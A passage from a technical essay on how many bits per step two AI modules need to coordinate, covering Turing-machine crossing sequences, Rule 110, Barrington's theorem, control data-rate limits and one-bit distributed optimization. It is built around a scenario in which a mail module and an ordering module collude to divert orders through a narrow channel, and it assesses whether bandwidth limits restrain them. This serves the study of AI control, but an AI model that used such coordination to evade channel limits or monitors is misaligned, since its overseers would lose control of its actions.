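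We can draw a line between two cells and treat the tape on each side as a module. Both modules have plenty of memory, but only the head crosses between them, and it carries only its state. In the 1960s, the engineer Fred Hennie studied the list of states in which the head crosses a given line, called a crossing sequence. As *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013) points out, this sequence contains all the information that the machine carries across the line, so it is the transcript of the communication between the two modules.

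A head with 256 states carries 8 bits per crossing, but a universal machine can work with far fewer. *0-State Universal Turing Machine* cites Claude Shannon's 1956 proof that two states, or one bit per crossing, are enough. To move more than one bit to the next cell, the head of Shannon's machine goes back and forth between the two cells until all the bits are across. One state is not enough on an ordinary tape, according to Neary and Woods's 2011 survey, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*.

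All these crossings take time. Suppose the mail module's 8,000-bit supplier list is at one end of a tape and the ordering module's copy, written backwards, is at the other, with 16,000 filler cells between them. If the copies agree, the whole tape is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same in both directions. *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) proves that a one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the tape's length to check whether the tape is a palindrome.

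The proof is the same as the one for comparing two strings, with crossing sequences in place of transcripts. If two different lists produced the same crossing sequence somewhere in the filler, joining the left part of one tape to the right part of the other would give an input that the machine wrongly accepts. Each of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible lists therefore needs its own crossing sequences. With 8 bits per crossing, at least one list forces the head to cross every line in the filler about 1,000 times. The filler has 16,000 lines, so the machine takes about 16 million steps on that list. *Old Ideas And Lower Bounds On SAT* (2010) credits the result to Hennie and adds that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

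The thousand crossings are C/R, the number of steps that two modules with a direct 8-bit link would need. The other factor, 16,000, is the distance the head has to cover each time, and it disappears if the machine can bring the lists together. Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out that a two-tape machine needs only a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, because it can copy one list onto the second tape and then read both at once. Separate modules in a data centre also avoid the head's travel, so the quadratic time that palindromes take on one tape doesn't indicate how long the modules would take.

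A one-tape machine can do much less if its time is also limited. Hennie proved that a machine that has to finish within a fixed multiple of the input's length, n, can recognize only regular languages, which are the patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory can check in one pass. *Theory of One Tape Linear Time Turing Machines* reports that Kobayashi later extended this result to any time limit that grows more slowly than n log n. Under such a limit, the machine can't even tell whether a row of a's is followed by the same number of b's.

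This is because the head then crosses each line only a constant number of times, so the total number of bits it can carry across stays fixed however long the input is. With more time, even a two-state head can eventually carry all the information across.

### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells with no head moving along it. All the cells update at the same moment, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. In the automaton called Rule 110, every cell holds a 0 or a 1. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both of its neighbors hold a 1. In each step, only one bit crosses the boundary between any two adjacent cells in each direction.

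Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Certain small patterns travel along the row at a steady speed and change when they collide. Cook arranged them so that their collisions imitate a cyclic tag system, a simple machine that cycles through a fixed list of strings. At each step, the machine removes the first symbol of its data, either Y or N. If the symbol is Y, it adds the current string to the end of the data.

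*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row for Rule 110. The data goes in the middle, the program repeats endlessly to its right, and another endless pattern on the left supplies the signals that fix new data in place. Cook also describes a two-state Turing machine that imitates Rule 110 by sweeping back and forth over its tape. Each sweep to the right computes one step for the whole row.

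Cook's construction stored numbers as rows of marks, so a number with 20 binary digits could require a million marks, and the running time grew exponentially. Neary and Woods stored the data compactly, which reduced the slowdown to a polynomial one, where the time grows as a fixed power of the original running time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) restates this result. A polynomial slowdown can still be severe. For 2-tag systems, a related model on which many of the smallest universal machines are based, Neary and Woods give a running time on the order of t⁴ log² t for a program that originally took t steps, which is around 10¹⁴ for a program of 1,000 steps.

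This result also implies that such a system can be hard to audit. In the worst case, nobody can predict what Rule 110 will do much faster than by running it, even with many computers in parallel. Avoiding this would require a general method for speeding up every polynomial-time computation with parallel hardware, and few researchers believe one exists.

Rule 110 shows that one bit per step can be enough for complex joint behavior. It is much weaker evidence of what modules are likely to do, because Cook had to arrange the starting row very carefully. The whole row also stores a lot of information, even though each cell holds only one bit.

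### Modules without memory

All the systems described so far keep information between steps, on a tape, in a row of cells or in a processor's memory. A designer might therefore wipe each module's memory after every step, so that only the message survives. A message with only five possible values holds about 2.3 bits, which must then contain everything the modules have already worked out.

This would hardly hinder the modules on some harmful tasks. In the search for a supplier on both lists, the mail module can send one bit in step 1 to indicate whether supplier 1 is on its list, then do the same for supplier 2 in step 2, and so on. In each step, the ordering module checks its own list for the same supplier and diverts the order if both lists contain it. Searching 8,000 suppliers takes 8,000 steps, and neither module has to remember anything, because both can identify the supplier from the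 step number.

Other tasks seem to need a memory. The natural way to check whether most of 1,000 conditions hold is to pass along a running count, which takes about 10 bits. In the early 1980s, Allan Borodin and colleagues conjectured that a fixed number of values could not replace such a count without an enormous number of steps. Barrington (1986), *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, disproved this by showing that five values are enough. In a lecture, Barrington (2019), *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem*, he recalls that his doctoral research began as an attempt to prove that programs limited to a fixed number of values are weak.

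In Barrington's model, the message is a number from 1 to 5. Each instruction reads one input bit and changes the number using one of two fixed tables, one for 0 and one for 1. The step number determines which bit to read and which tables to use. Every table is a permutation, meaning it never maps two of the five numbers to the same number.

Take any formula made of AND, OR and NOT. The aim is a list of instructions that leaves every number unchanged if the formula is false, and moves every number along a fixed cycle through all five if the formula is true. One such cycle is (1 2 3 4 5), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on, and 5 back to 1. If the first message is 1, the last message is then 1 for "false" and some other number for "true". Barrington builds the list from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

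1. A single input bit takes one instruction, which leaves the number alone if the bit is 0 and moves it along the cycle if the bit is 1.
2. Any cycle through all five numbers can replace any other, because the two differ only in how one names the numbers. The first and last instructions can include the renaming in their tables, so it adds no steps.
3. For NOT, the last instruction also moves the number one place back along the cycle. A true formula now leaves the number where it was, and a false one moves it along the reversed cycle. Renaming turns this into the desired cycle.
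4. For "A and B", run the instructions for A with the cycle (1 2 3 4 5), then those for B with the cycle (1 3 5 4 2). Then run A again with its cycle reversed, and finally B with its cycle reversed.
5. "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)", so it needs nothing new.

The trick is in the fourth item. If A is false, both runs of A do nothing, and the second run of B undoes the first. If B is false, the two runs of A cancel in the same way. If both are true, the number goes through one cycle, then the other, then the first in reverse, then the second in reverse. Mathematicians call this combination a commutator. It would also cancel if the order of the two cycles made no difference. But the order does matter for these two, and together the four moves form a new cycle, (1 3 2 5 4). When A and B are single input bits and the first message is 1, the messages are as follows:

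| A | B | After A | After B | After A reversed | After B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Only the last row ends on a number other than 1. The modules have computed "A and B", although one could not read the value of A from any message along the way without knowing the step.

Each AND or OR requires four runs of smaller programs. A formula has depth d if at most d of these operations lie between any input and the result, and its program then has at most 4ᵈ instructions. The trick does not work with four numbers, and Rao (2022) notes in *Lecture 2* that nobody has proved the theorem for four by other means.

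In the case of the mail and ordering modules, whichever module holds the next input bit carries out the next instruction. If one module holds several bits in a row, it can carry out all those instructions in a single step. Both modules need access to their inputs throughout and a clock to tell them which step it is. They can then evaluate any formula over everything they jointly know through a 3-bit channel, even if their memories are wiped. If they have no clock, make no random choices and see inputs that never change, a repeated message leads to the same reply as before, so with 8-bit messages they start repeating the same exchanges after at most 256 of them.

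The theorem is much less alarming for deep formulas. At depth 10, the upper limit of 4ᵈ is about a million steps, or 17 minutes at 1,000 steps per second. At depth 20, it is about 1.1 trillion steps, or 35 years. This limit is for a general method, and a particular task may have a far shorter program, as the search through the supplier lists shows.

Rao also proves a converse. A program that has 2ᵈ instructions and passes on one of a fixed number of values can be turned into a circuit whose depth is only proportional to d. To build the circuit, one repeatedly halves the program, works out in parallel what each half does to every possible value, and combines the results with a fixed number of logical operations. Such programs therefore can't do in a reasonable number of steps anything that requires a very deep circuit, which almost certainly includes predicting Rule 110. A designer should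 not take much comfort from this, because Barrington's instructions look up one bit each, whereas a real module can do a long computation on its own inputs within one step. Such modules can still run Barrington's programs, but the converse does not limit them.

Someone also has to write the program. Barrington's construction builds it from a known formula, and nothing in the proof suggests that training would find it. The program would also be fragile. A permutation never sends two numbers to the same place, so a message that is wrong once stays wrong until the end. If a module makes one random mistake per million steps, about 65% of runs of a depth-10 program that uses all 4¹⁰ steps will contain at least one mistake.

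## Bits per step needed to control a system or find a joint optimum

In all the tasks so far, the inputs stay the same while the modules communicate. A supplier list does not change overnight, so bits sent yesterday are still useful today, and a narrow channel only delays the result. But some goals require a module to keep acting on something that changes. Suppose customers who hear of a shortage order more, so the shortage grows by half every day unless someone corrects it. Only the mail module can see how large the shortage is, and only the ordering module can correct it. After ten days without news, any error in the ordering module's last estimate will have grown 58-fold.

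A goal of this kind needs a steady flow of bits for as long as the goal lasts, whereas finding a fixed optimum, such as the cheapest way to divide one order between two suppliers, needs only a finite total. This matters for premise 4 because a limit on R can make the steady flow impossible, however many steps the modules have.

### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem from control theory gives the size of the steady flow for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus whatever the controller adds. Along certain directions, the matrix multiplies the state by a number λ, its eigenvalue for that direction. If |λ| is greater than 1, errors in that direction grow, and the eigenvalue is called unstable.

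Suppose that one module sees the state and another controls the system. Both know the matrix and all past actions, but the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere within a certain region. Consider the unstable directions alone. In one step, the system stretches the region and multiplies its volume by the product of the unstable |λ|. The controller's action moves the whole region without changing its volume. A message of R bits can divide the region into at most 2ᴿ parts, and the largest part has at least 1/2ᴿ of the volume. In the worst case, the volume therefore grows at every step unless 2ᴿ is at least as large as the product. Taking logarithms and leaving some margin for disturbances gives

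R > Σ log₂|λ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues.

For example, take a system with eigenvalues 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.9, so the volume of the region of possible states shrinks even without messages. But the region still grows in two directions, so the controller would lose track of the state. Only the eigenvalues above 1 add to the required rate, which is 0.585 + 0.263 = 0.848 bits per step. A channel that averages six bits every seven steps is just fast enough. Five bits every six steps are too few, because the region's area across the two growing directions increases by a factor of 34 in that time and the messages divide it by only 32. After 600 steps, the area would be about 445 times its original size.

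The controller needs slightly more than one bit in the time an error takes to double. The shortage doubles in about 1.7 days, so one bit a day is enough to control it.

A stricter goal needs more bits. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) uses the same comparison of volumes for a controller that must make the error shrink at a set speed. The number of bits then depends on that speed as well as on the system. If the error in the example has to halve at every step, the two unstable directions need one extra bit each, for a total of 2.85 bits per step. The third direction needs no extra bits because the error there already halves without control.

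*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) makes the argument exact by replacing volume with entropy, a measure of uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Over any period, the average information per step from the sensors equals the sum in the theorem plus the fall in uncertainty from start to finish divided by the number of steps. This second term shrinks over longer periods because the system has to be located only once. The sum remains because it is the rate at which the system generates uncertainty, as Ranade and Sahai (2017) describe it in *Control Capacity*.

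Real systems are rarely linear. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the formula still gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at a resting point, if the eigenvalues come from the system's linear approximation at that point. Keeping the system within a larger region, or bringing it back from anywhere, is a different problem. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which simulates a walking machine, warns against using the growth rate of small errors as a threshold for nonlinear systems. After a fault, such a machine can follow the wrong path while remaining perfectly predictable.

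### What one bit per step can stabilize

The theorem gives an average rate, but many channels send exactly one symbol from a fixed set at each step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues worked out how many symbols such a channel needs in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018). In their model, each step multiplies a quantity X by a gain a, adds random noise and subtracts the controller's action. The smallest number of symbols that can keep the average size of X bounded is ⌊a⌋ + 1, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number.

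One bit provides two symbols, which is enough for any gain of at least 1 and less than 2. Kostina and colleagues say that many realistic systems fall in this range. At a gain of exactly 2, the controller needs three symbols. An 8-bit channel provides 256 symbols, which is enough for any gain below 256.

The one-bit method is simple if the noise never exceeds a known limit. Suppose the gain is 1.5, the noise is at most 1, and both modules know that X lies between −100 and 100. The sensor sends only the sign of X. If X is positive, the controller subtracts 75, which is the midpoint of the positive half, 50, multiplied by the gain. An X of 60 becomes 90 − 75 = 15, plus or minus the noise. X now lies between −76 and 76. The modules repeat the procedure with 76 in place of 100, then with 58, and so on. The limit on X approaches 4, where the noise adds back as much as each step removes. No one-bit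 strategy can guarantee a tighter limit. The limit rises sharply as the gain approaches 2, reaching 200 at a gain of 1.99, so a barely sufficient channel keeps the system bounded but controls it poorly.

This method fails when the noise has no known limit, because eventually a large disturbance pushes X outside the range that both modules assume. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor occasionally use its bit to report whether X is still within the range. If it is not, the controller stops acting, and the modules widen the range exponentially until it contains X again. Earlier methods needed an extra symbol to signal that X had left the range. The result also holds if messages arrive with a fixed delay or the channel loses a small fraction of them.

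### Noisy channels and unreliable actions

Larger losses cause a different problem, because a controller can't wait for errors to be corrected while the system drifts further away. Shannon capacity, the usual measure of a noisy channel, is the highest rate at which the channel can deliver bits with as few errors as one likes, provided that the receiver can wait. Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that control depends on a stricter measure, called anytime capacity. This is the highest rate at which the channel can deliver bits while the chance that the receiver is still wrong about a bit falls exponentially, at a required speed, as the bit gets older. The faster the system's errors grow, the faster this chance has to fall.

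In the second part of the paper, Sahai and Mitter give an example with two quantities, whose errors grow by about 27% and 3.5% per step. Over a perfect channel, 0.392 bits per step are enough to control both. The channel in the example loses each bit with probability 0.4, and the sender finds out which bits it lost, so the Shannon capacity is 0.6 bits per step. If all bits wait in one queue and the sender repeats each until it arrives, it can't keep the average cube of the error bounded. Long delays are rare, but errors grow exponentially while they last, so the channel can deliver only about 0.38 bits per step quickly enough for this goal. The sender can meet the goal by giving priority to bits about the quantity whose errors grow faster.

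An auditor who knows only a channel's capacity in bits therefore can't tell exactly what two modules could control through it. Noise only makes control harder, so a designer who relies on capacity alone at least errs on the safe side.

Unreliable actions limit control in a similar way. Ranade and Sahai's control capacity measures, in bits, how fast a controller can reduce uncertainty when its actions have unpredictable effects. If each action fails with probability one quarter, the capacity for keeping the average squared error bounded is 1 bit per step. The controller then can't keep that error bounded in a system whose errors more than double each step, even if it sees the state perfectly. Making a module's actions less reliable would restrain it, and extra bandwidth could not undo the restraint, but it would hamper the module's legitimate work just as much.

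### Two agents that steer one system

In the cases so far, one module observes and the other acts. *Control Communication Complexity of Distributed Actions* (Wong and Baillieul, 2012) considers two agents that both act on the same system. Each agent privately chooses an option from a finite list. Both know the target matrix, a table of the outcome the system should reach for each pair of choices. A control protocol determines how each agent acts, given its own choice and what it has observed. The control communication complexity is the number of bits the agents exchange in the worst case, under the protocol that minimizes that number. This measure adapts Yao's to a particular physical system.

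In one of Wong and Baillieul's examples, Alice and Bob jog in the same park and want their paths to cross only if both are in a good mood. They could arrange this by phone, but they may also manage without a call by choosing suitable routes. Wong and Baillieul ask how much more effort the agents must spend if they do not communicate. They study systems whose outcome is bilinear, meaning it is proportional to each agent's input when the other's stays fixed.

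In a simple system of this type, bits can replace effort. Suppose the outcome is the product of Alice's effort u and Bob's effort v. It should be 1 if both are in a good mood and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimize is u² + v², and all four combinations of moods are equally likely.

| Bits exchanged | What the agents do | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each makes an effort of 1 when in a good mood | 1 |
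| 1 | Alice tells Bob her mood. She makes an effort of 0.84 when hers is good, and Bob makes one of 1.19 only when both are | 0.71 |
| 2 | Both know both moods, and each makes an effort of 1 only when both are good | 0.5 |

Without messages, each agent often wastes effort because the other does nothing. For other target matrices, the agents can't reach the goal at all without a message. Suppose the outcome should be 1 when the two moods match and 0 otherwise. No fixed efforts work, because each agent would need a nonzero effort in both moods, and the product would then never be 0. If Alice uses one bit to tell Bob her mood, she can always make an effort of 1 and let Bob's effort determine the outcome.

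Wong and Baillieul calculate the control effort needed at two extremes, when the agents don't communicate and when they fully know each other's choices. The difference is the most effort that any number of bits can save. They assume that the agents know the starting state and that there is no noise, and they say much less about protocols with several rounds, in which the agents can also signal to each other through the system they control. Still, agents with a narrow channel may be able to reach a joint goal with more effort, perhaps enough for a monitor to notice the extra activity.

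Modules also only need to share information that would change a decision. *A Framework for Rate Efficient Control of Distributed Discrete Systems* (Ren, Torabi and Walsh, 2017) calculates how much information separate observers must exchange at each step to act as well as a controller that sees everything. Its main example is a mobile-phone base station that decides which user to serve next. The station knows how much data is waiting for each user, and each phone knows how good its own connection is. A phone can send the same message for two levels of connection quality if the best decision never depends on which one it has.

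The saving can be large. Suppose the mail module distinguishes 1,000 levels of demand, and the ordering module should place an order only if demand exceeds its stock, which has one of three known levels. The mail module then only has to send which of four ranges demand falls in, which takes 2 bits instead of 10. If several decisions are equally good, the designer can also pick the rule that needs the fewest bits. Ren and colleagues derive their limits for observers with independent observations. The minimum is generally unknown when observations overlap.

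### Agreeing by signs

Modules that look for a fixed optimum often start with different values and have to agree on one. In Doostmohammadian's *Single-Bit Consensus with Finite-Time Convergence* (2020), each agent moves its value up or down at a constant speed, depending only on whether each neighbor's value is higher or lower. The highest value therefore always falls and the lowest always rises. If every link has a weight of at least w, the agents agree within (highest − lowest)/(2w) units of time. For example, values between 0 and 100 with weights of 1 meet within 50 units. The method needs a network in which information from one agent can reach all the others. If messages arrive late, the values overshoot and keep oscillating around each other.

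Zhang, You and Başar (2017), in *Distributed Discrete-time Optimization in Multi-agent Networks Using only Sign of Relative State*, had already used such comparisons for optimization, in a step-by-step counterpart to an earlier continuous-time method. Each of n agents has its own cost function fᵢ, and together they look for the value x that minimizes the sum. At each step, agent i updates its value xᵢ as follows:

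xᵢ ← xᵢ − ρ × [fᵢ′(xᵢ) + p × Σ sign(xᵢ − xⱼ)],

where ρ is the step size, p is a fixed penalty, and the sum runs over the agent's neighbors j. The slope fᵢ′ pulls the agent toward its own favorite value, and the signs pull it toward its neighbors.

The pull toward a neighbor depends only on the sign of the difference between the two agents' values, so it is equally strong however small the difference is. If this pull is stronger than any agent's own preference, the agents can't settle on values that stay slightly apart, as they would if the pull weakened with distance. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agents reach the exact optimum if p is greater than nc/(2l) and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Here c is the steepest slope of any cost function, all links have weight 1, and the network stays connected after the loss of any l − 1 links.

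The proof requires a fixed network with links in both directions and convex cost functions, which are bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. With the best choice of step sizes, the error after k steps is at most on the order of ln k/√k. Going from ten thousand steps to a million reduces this bound to 15% of what it was. That is slow, but with this type of method, agents that exchange exact differences do essentially no better than agents that exchange coarse messages. A constant step size brings the agents close to the optimum faster but leaves an error proportional to the step size.

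Calling these methods one-bit is somewhat misleading for modules joined by a channel, because in effect something outside the modules compares their numbers for them. A robot can see whether its neighbor is to its left or right, but a module that knows only its own number can't tell whether it is larger than another module's. To find out without ever erring, two modules with n-bit numbers would have to exchange at least n bits, because the comparison would also show whether the numbers are equal.

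### Dividing a fixed total with one-bit messages

An algorithm published in October 2026 avoids this problem, because each agent sends a sign that it can work out alone. In *Low-Bit Distributed Constrained Optimization with Application to Optimal Scheduling and Allocation*, Doostmohammadian and Pequito (2026) consider agents that must divide a fixed total, such as the electricity a group of generators must supply. Their combined cost is lowest when all agents have the same marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. At each step, every agent tells its neighbors whether its marginal cost is positive or negative. If two neighbors send different signs, a small amount shifts from the one with the positive sign to the one with the negative sign, which leaves the total unchanged.

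The proof assumes cost functions whose curvature stays between two positive limits, and a connected network in which the weights of each agent's incoming and outgoing links balance. The agents also need longer messages once, at the start, to find a division that adds up. After that, unless the process stalls, it comes within a distance of the optimum proportional to the step size. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, Doostmohammadian and Pequito report that the method needed a sixtieth to a fifth of the bits that other methods used to reach a target accuracy. Unlike the one-bit method with its fixed step size, the methods with longer messages went on to find the exact optimum.

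The method may also stall, which is more serious. According to one of the paper's lemmas, the process stops wherever all the signs agree, and that point may be far from the optimum. Suppose that two agents divide 10 units at costs of x² and 2y². If they start with 5 units each, their marginal costs are 10 and 20. Both are positive, so nothing moves and the total cost stays at 75, although a division into 6⅔ and 3⅓ would cost only 66⅔. The same should happen in the simulation with 1,000 generators, because the published cost formula makes every marginal cost positive throughout the permitted range. The method could not leave a permitted starting point, so the savings reported for that case are hard to reconcile with the lemma.

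The agents could avoid stalling by agreeing on a reference price and each reporting whether its marginal cost is above or below it. With a price of 13⅓, one agent would report "above" and the other "below" until they reached the best division. They would first have to find this price, but this can also take very few bits.

### Searching for a point and a price at once

*Communication Complexity of Convex Optimization* (Tsitsiklis and Luo, 1987) had already described a method that finds the optimum and the price together. It works for two modules and one unknown number, and each module sends one bit per exchange. In the example of the 10 units, the mail module has the cost of ordering x units from one supplier, x², and the ordering module has the cost of ordering the rest from another, 2(10 − x)². Ordering one more unit from the first supplier costs about 2x and saves about 4(10 − x) at the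 second, and the best x makes these amounts equal.

Both modules keep track of a range for x and a range for the price at the optimum. In each exchange, they take the middle of both ranges. The mail module sends a 1 if its cost for one more unit is above the middle price, and the ordering module sends a 1 if its saving is. If only the saving is above, x should be larger, and if only the cost is above, x should be smaller. Two equal bits reveal on which side of the middle the price at the optimum lies. Starting with a range of 0 to 10 for x and 0 to 40 for the price, the search goes like this:

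| Exchange | x tested | Price tested | Cost and mail module's bit | Saving and ordering module's bit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 10 → 0 | 20 → 0 | Price is at most 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 → 0 | 20 → 1 | x is at least 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 → 1 | 10 → 0 | x is at most 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 10 | 12.5 → 1 | 15 → 1 | Price is at least 10 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 15 | 12.5 → 0 | 15 → 0 | Price is at most 15 |
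| 6 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 12.5 → 0 | 15 → 1 | x is at least 6.25 |

After 12 bits, x lies between 6.25 and 7.5. Each exchange halves one of the two ranges, so the modules come within ε of the optimum after about 2 × log₂(1/ε) exchanges. An accuracy of one in a million takes about 40 exchanges, whereas a method that needs on the order of 1/ε² steps would take roughly a trillion. The October 2026 algorithm is therefore slow because of its fixed step size, not its one-bit messages.

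### The minimum number of bits

The total number of bits rises when there is more than one unknown number. Tsitsiklis and Luo proved a lower bound on the bits two modules must exchange to find the best point in n dimensions, where each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the function Alice wants to minimize is zero everywhere, and Bob's is the squared distance from a point that only he knows. Alice has to name a point where Bob's function is at most ε, so it must lie within √ε of Bob's point.

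Tsitsiklis and Luo argue that Alice's answer can depend only on the bits she receives, so c bits allow her at most 2ᶜ different answers. Bob's point could be anywhere in the space, and one of these answers must lie within √ε of it, so balls of radius √ε around the answers must cover the whole space. When the number of dimensions n is large, each ball takes up a tiny fraction of the space, and comparing the volumes shows that Bob must send on the order of n × (log n + log(1/ε)) bits.

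The table uses this comparison of volumes to give the minimum for a typical error of 0.01 per coordinate, with an 8-bit channel and 1,000 steps per second.

| Unknown numbers | Minimum bits | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 575 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 575,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 575 million | 6.7 days |

Tsitsiklis and Luo also gave a method for costs whose curvature stays between two positive limits. It uses at most about log n times the minimum number of bits. The modules repeatedly move down the slope of their combined cost. As they approach the optimum, their moves get shorter and the slope changes less between moves, so they send only a correction to the previous slope, on an ever finer scale.

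Alistarh and Korhonen (2020), in *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, proved a lower bound on the bits that N machines must send to minimise their combined cost. When each machine's cost is the squared distance from its own private point, the best joint answer is the average of all the points. A coordinator that knows this average very accurately, and knows every point but one, can work out the missing point by multiplying the average by N and subtracting the others. Each machine's messages must therefore contain enough information to identify all d coordinates of its point. In total, the machines need at least on the order of N × d × log(βd/(Nε)) bits, where β measures the curvature of the combined cost and ε is the error allowed in that cost.

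The result holds even if the machines use random bits, sometimes make errors and need only one of them to learn the answer. It rules out methods that would save much more communication than current ones do. Methods that send fewer bits per step need more steps in the worst case, as T ≥ C/(kR) requires. The result does not cover large numbers of machines with a loose tolerance, because the condition in the proof fails. In that case, a random sample of the machines can be enough to find a good answer, and the rest need not send anything.

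These totals are modest because the costs are convex, so the modules can use the slope at any point to decide where to look next. Alistarh and Korhonen prove higher minimums for costs that are not convex. The search for a supplier on both lists is an extreme case, in which each module assigns a cost of 0 to the suppliers on its list and 1 to all others, and a total of 0 means a match. If the modules instead look for a plan made up of 12 choices with ten options each, there are a trillion plans. In the worst case, the number of bits they need is proportional to the number of plans, and a trillion bits would occupy the 8-bit channel for four years. Plans whose parts interact in arbitrary ways are therefore much harder to find jointly than plans that the modules can improve gradually.

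### Growth with dimension and instability

About one bit per step is often enough for simple goals, such as holding one slowly growing quantity in place or agreeing on one number. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of independent quantities. For a fixed optimum with convex costs, extra dimensions increase the total number of bits, which the modules can still send if they have enough steps, but for control, extra dimensions increase the number of bits needed at each step. For example, modules that exchange one 8-bit message a day can hold at most 13 independent shortages that each grow by half every day, because each requires 0.585 bits per day. They could not hold fourteen, however many days they had. If the shortages grew by 1% a day, the modules could hold 557.

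Here a limit on bits per step does restrain joint action, and premise 4 holds. But the limit applies only if the acting module has no other way to observe the system and the channel is slow compared with the system. At 1,000 steps per second, the same 8-bit channel carries more than a billion bits in the time one of these shortages takes to double, enough to control about a billion of them.

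## How much optimization one bit can add

Keeping a shortage in check takes a steady flow of bits, but many harmful acts happen only once. For these, premise 4 rests on the intuition that a few bits can carry only a little optimization. The lower bounds from communication complexity can't confirm this, because they apply only to reliable success. Testing the intuition requires a way to measure optimization in bits.

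### Bits of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is −log₂ of the share of all possible outcomes that serve the goal at least as well as the outcome reached, so a smaller share means more optimization.

Suppose a diverted order could go to any of eight suppliers, and it goes to the one that ranks second for the hidden goal. Two of the eight outcomes are at least this good, a share of one quarter, so this counts as 2 bits of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same numbers and suggests replacing the share with a probability. Two bits then means there was a one-quarter chance of doing at least this well by default. For two modules, a natural default is the best they could do without exchanging messages.

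On this scale, a result that takes a million random tries to match counts as 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that this number reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. Large effects that take few bits to reach are more worrying for safety. If one of four valves floods a factory, picking that valve takes only 2 bits.

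Other measures try to include how good the outcomes are by using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its desirability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, with the worst outcome as the zero point. Adding a terrible outcome that never happens changes this share. Almost all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome, and the number of bits falls towards zero.

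John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has shown that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the outcome's description as short as possible, in a code that gives preferred outcomes short descriptions. This also measures optimization in bits, but each extra bit is one extra unit of utility. The size of that unit is arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. No measure has become standard, and how much one bit of communication can add depends on the measure used.

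### Feedback and entropy

In one measure, a bit of information is worth at most one bit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, judge a controller by how much it reduces the entropy of a system. They compare a controller that observes the system with a blind one, and prove that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I.

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the observing controller achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. I is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller has about the system's state.

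In the simplest example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the bit can't reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller misreads the bit 11% of the time, it gets only half a bit of information and removes only half a bit of entropy.

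*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, contains a short proof. Once the controller has made a particular observation, its action is fixed. It then acts like a blind controller that started with less uncertainty, so it can remove at most ΔH_blind of what remains. On average, the observation reduces the initial entropy H to H − I bits, so the final entropy is at least H − I − ΔH_blind for somebody who knows the observation. Somebody who doesn't know it is at least as uncertain, so the total reduction can't exceed I + ΔH_blind.

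The result covers one action. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended it from entropy to more general convex cost functions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for repeated actions. In their version for a series of actions, Touchette and Lloyd count only the new information at each step, so the permitted reduction grows with each step.

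The bound is also weaker than it looks, because ΔH_blind is the best blind result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. The proof has to allow for other starting distributions because an observation changes the controller's distribution.

For example, imagine a machine with 1,024 settings, one of which is "off". It starts in setting A or B with equal probability. If a controller names the current setting, the machine switches off. If it names any other, the machine jumps to a random setting other than "off". A blind controller can do no better than name A, which is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 6. A controller that has received one bit about the setting can always switch the machine off, which brings the entropy to 0. That one bit therefore makes the final entropy about six bits lower than acting blindly from the same start would. This does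 not violate the bound. If the setting were certain from the start, a blind controller could keep the entropy at 0, so ΔH_blind is 0, and the observing controller reduces the entropy by only one bit, from 1 to 0.

### A 50-bit password

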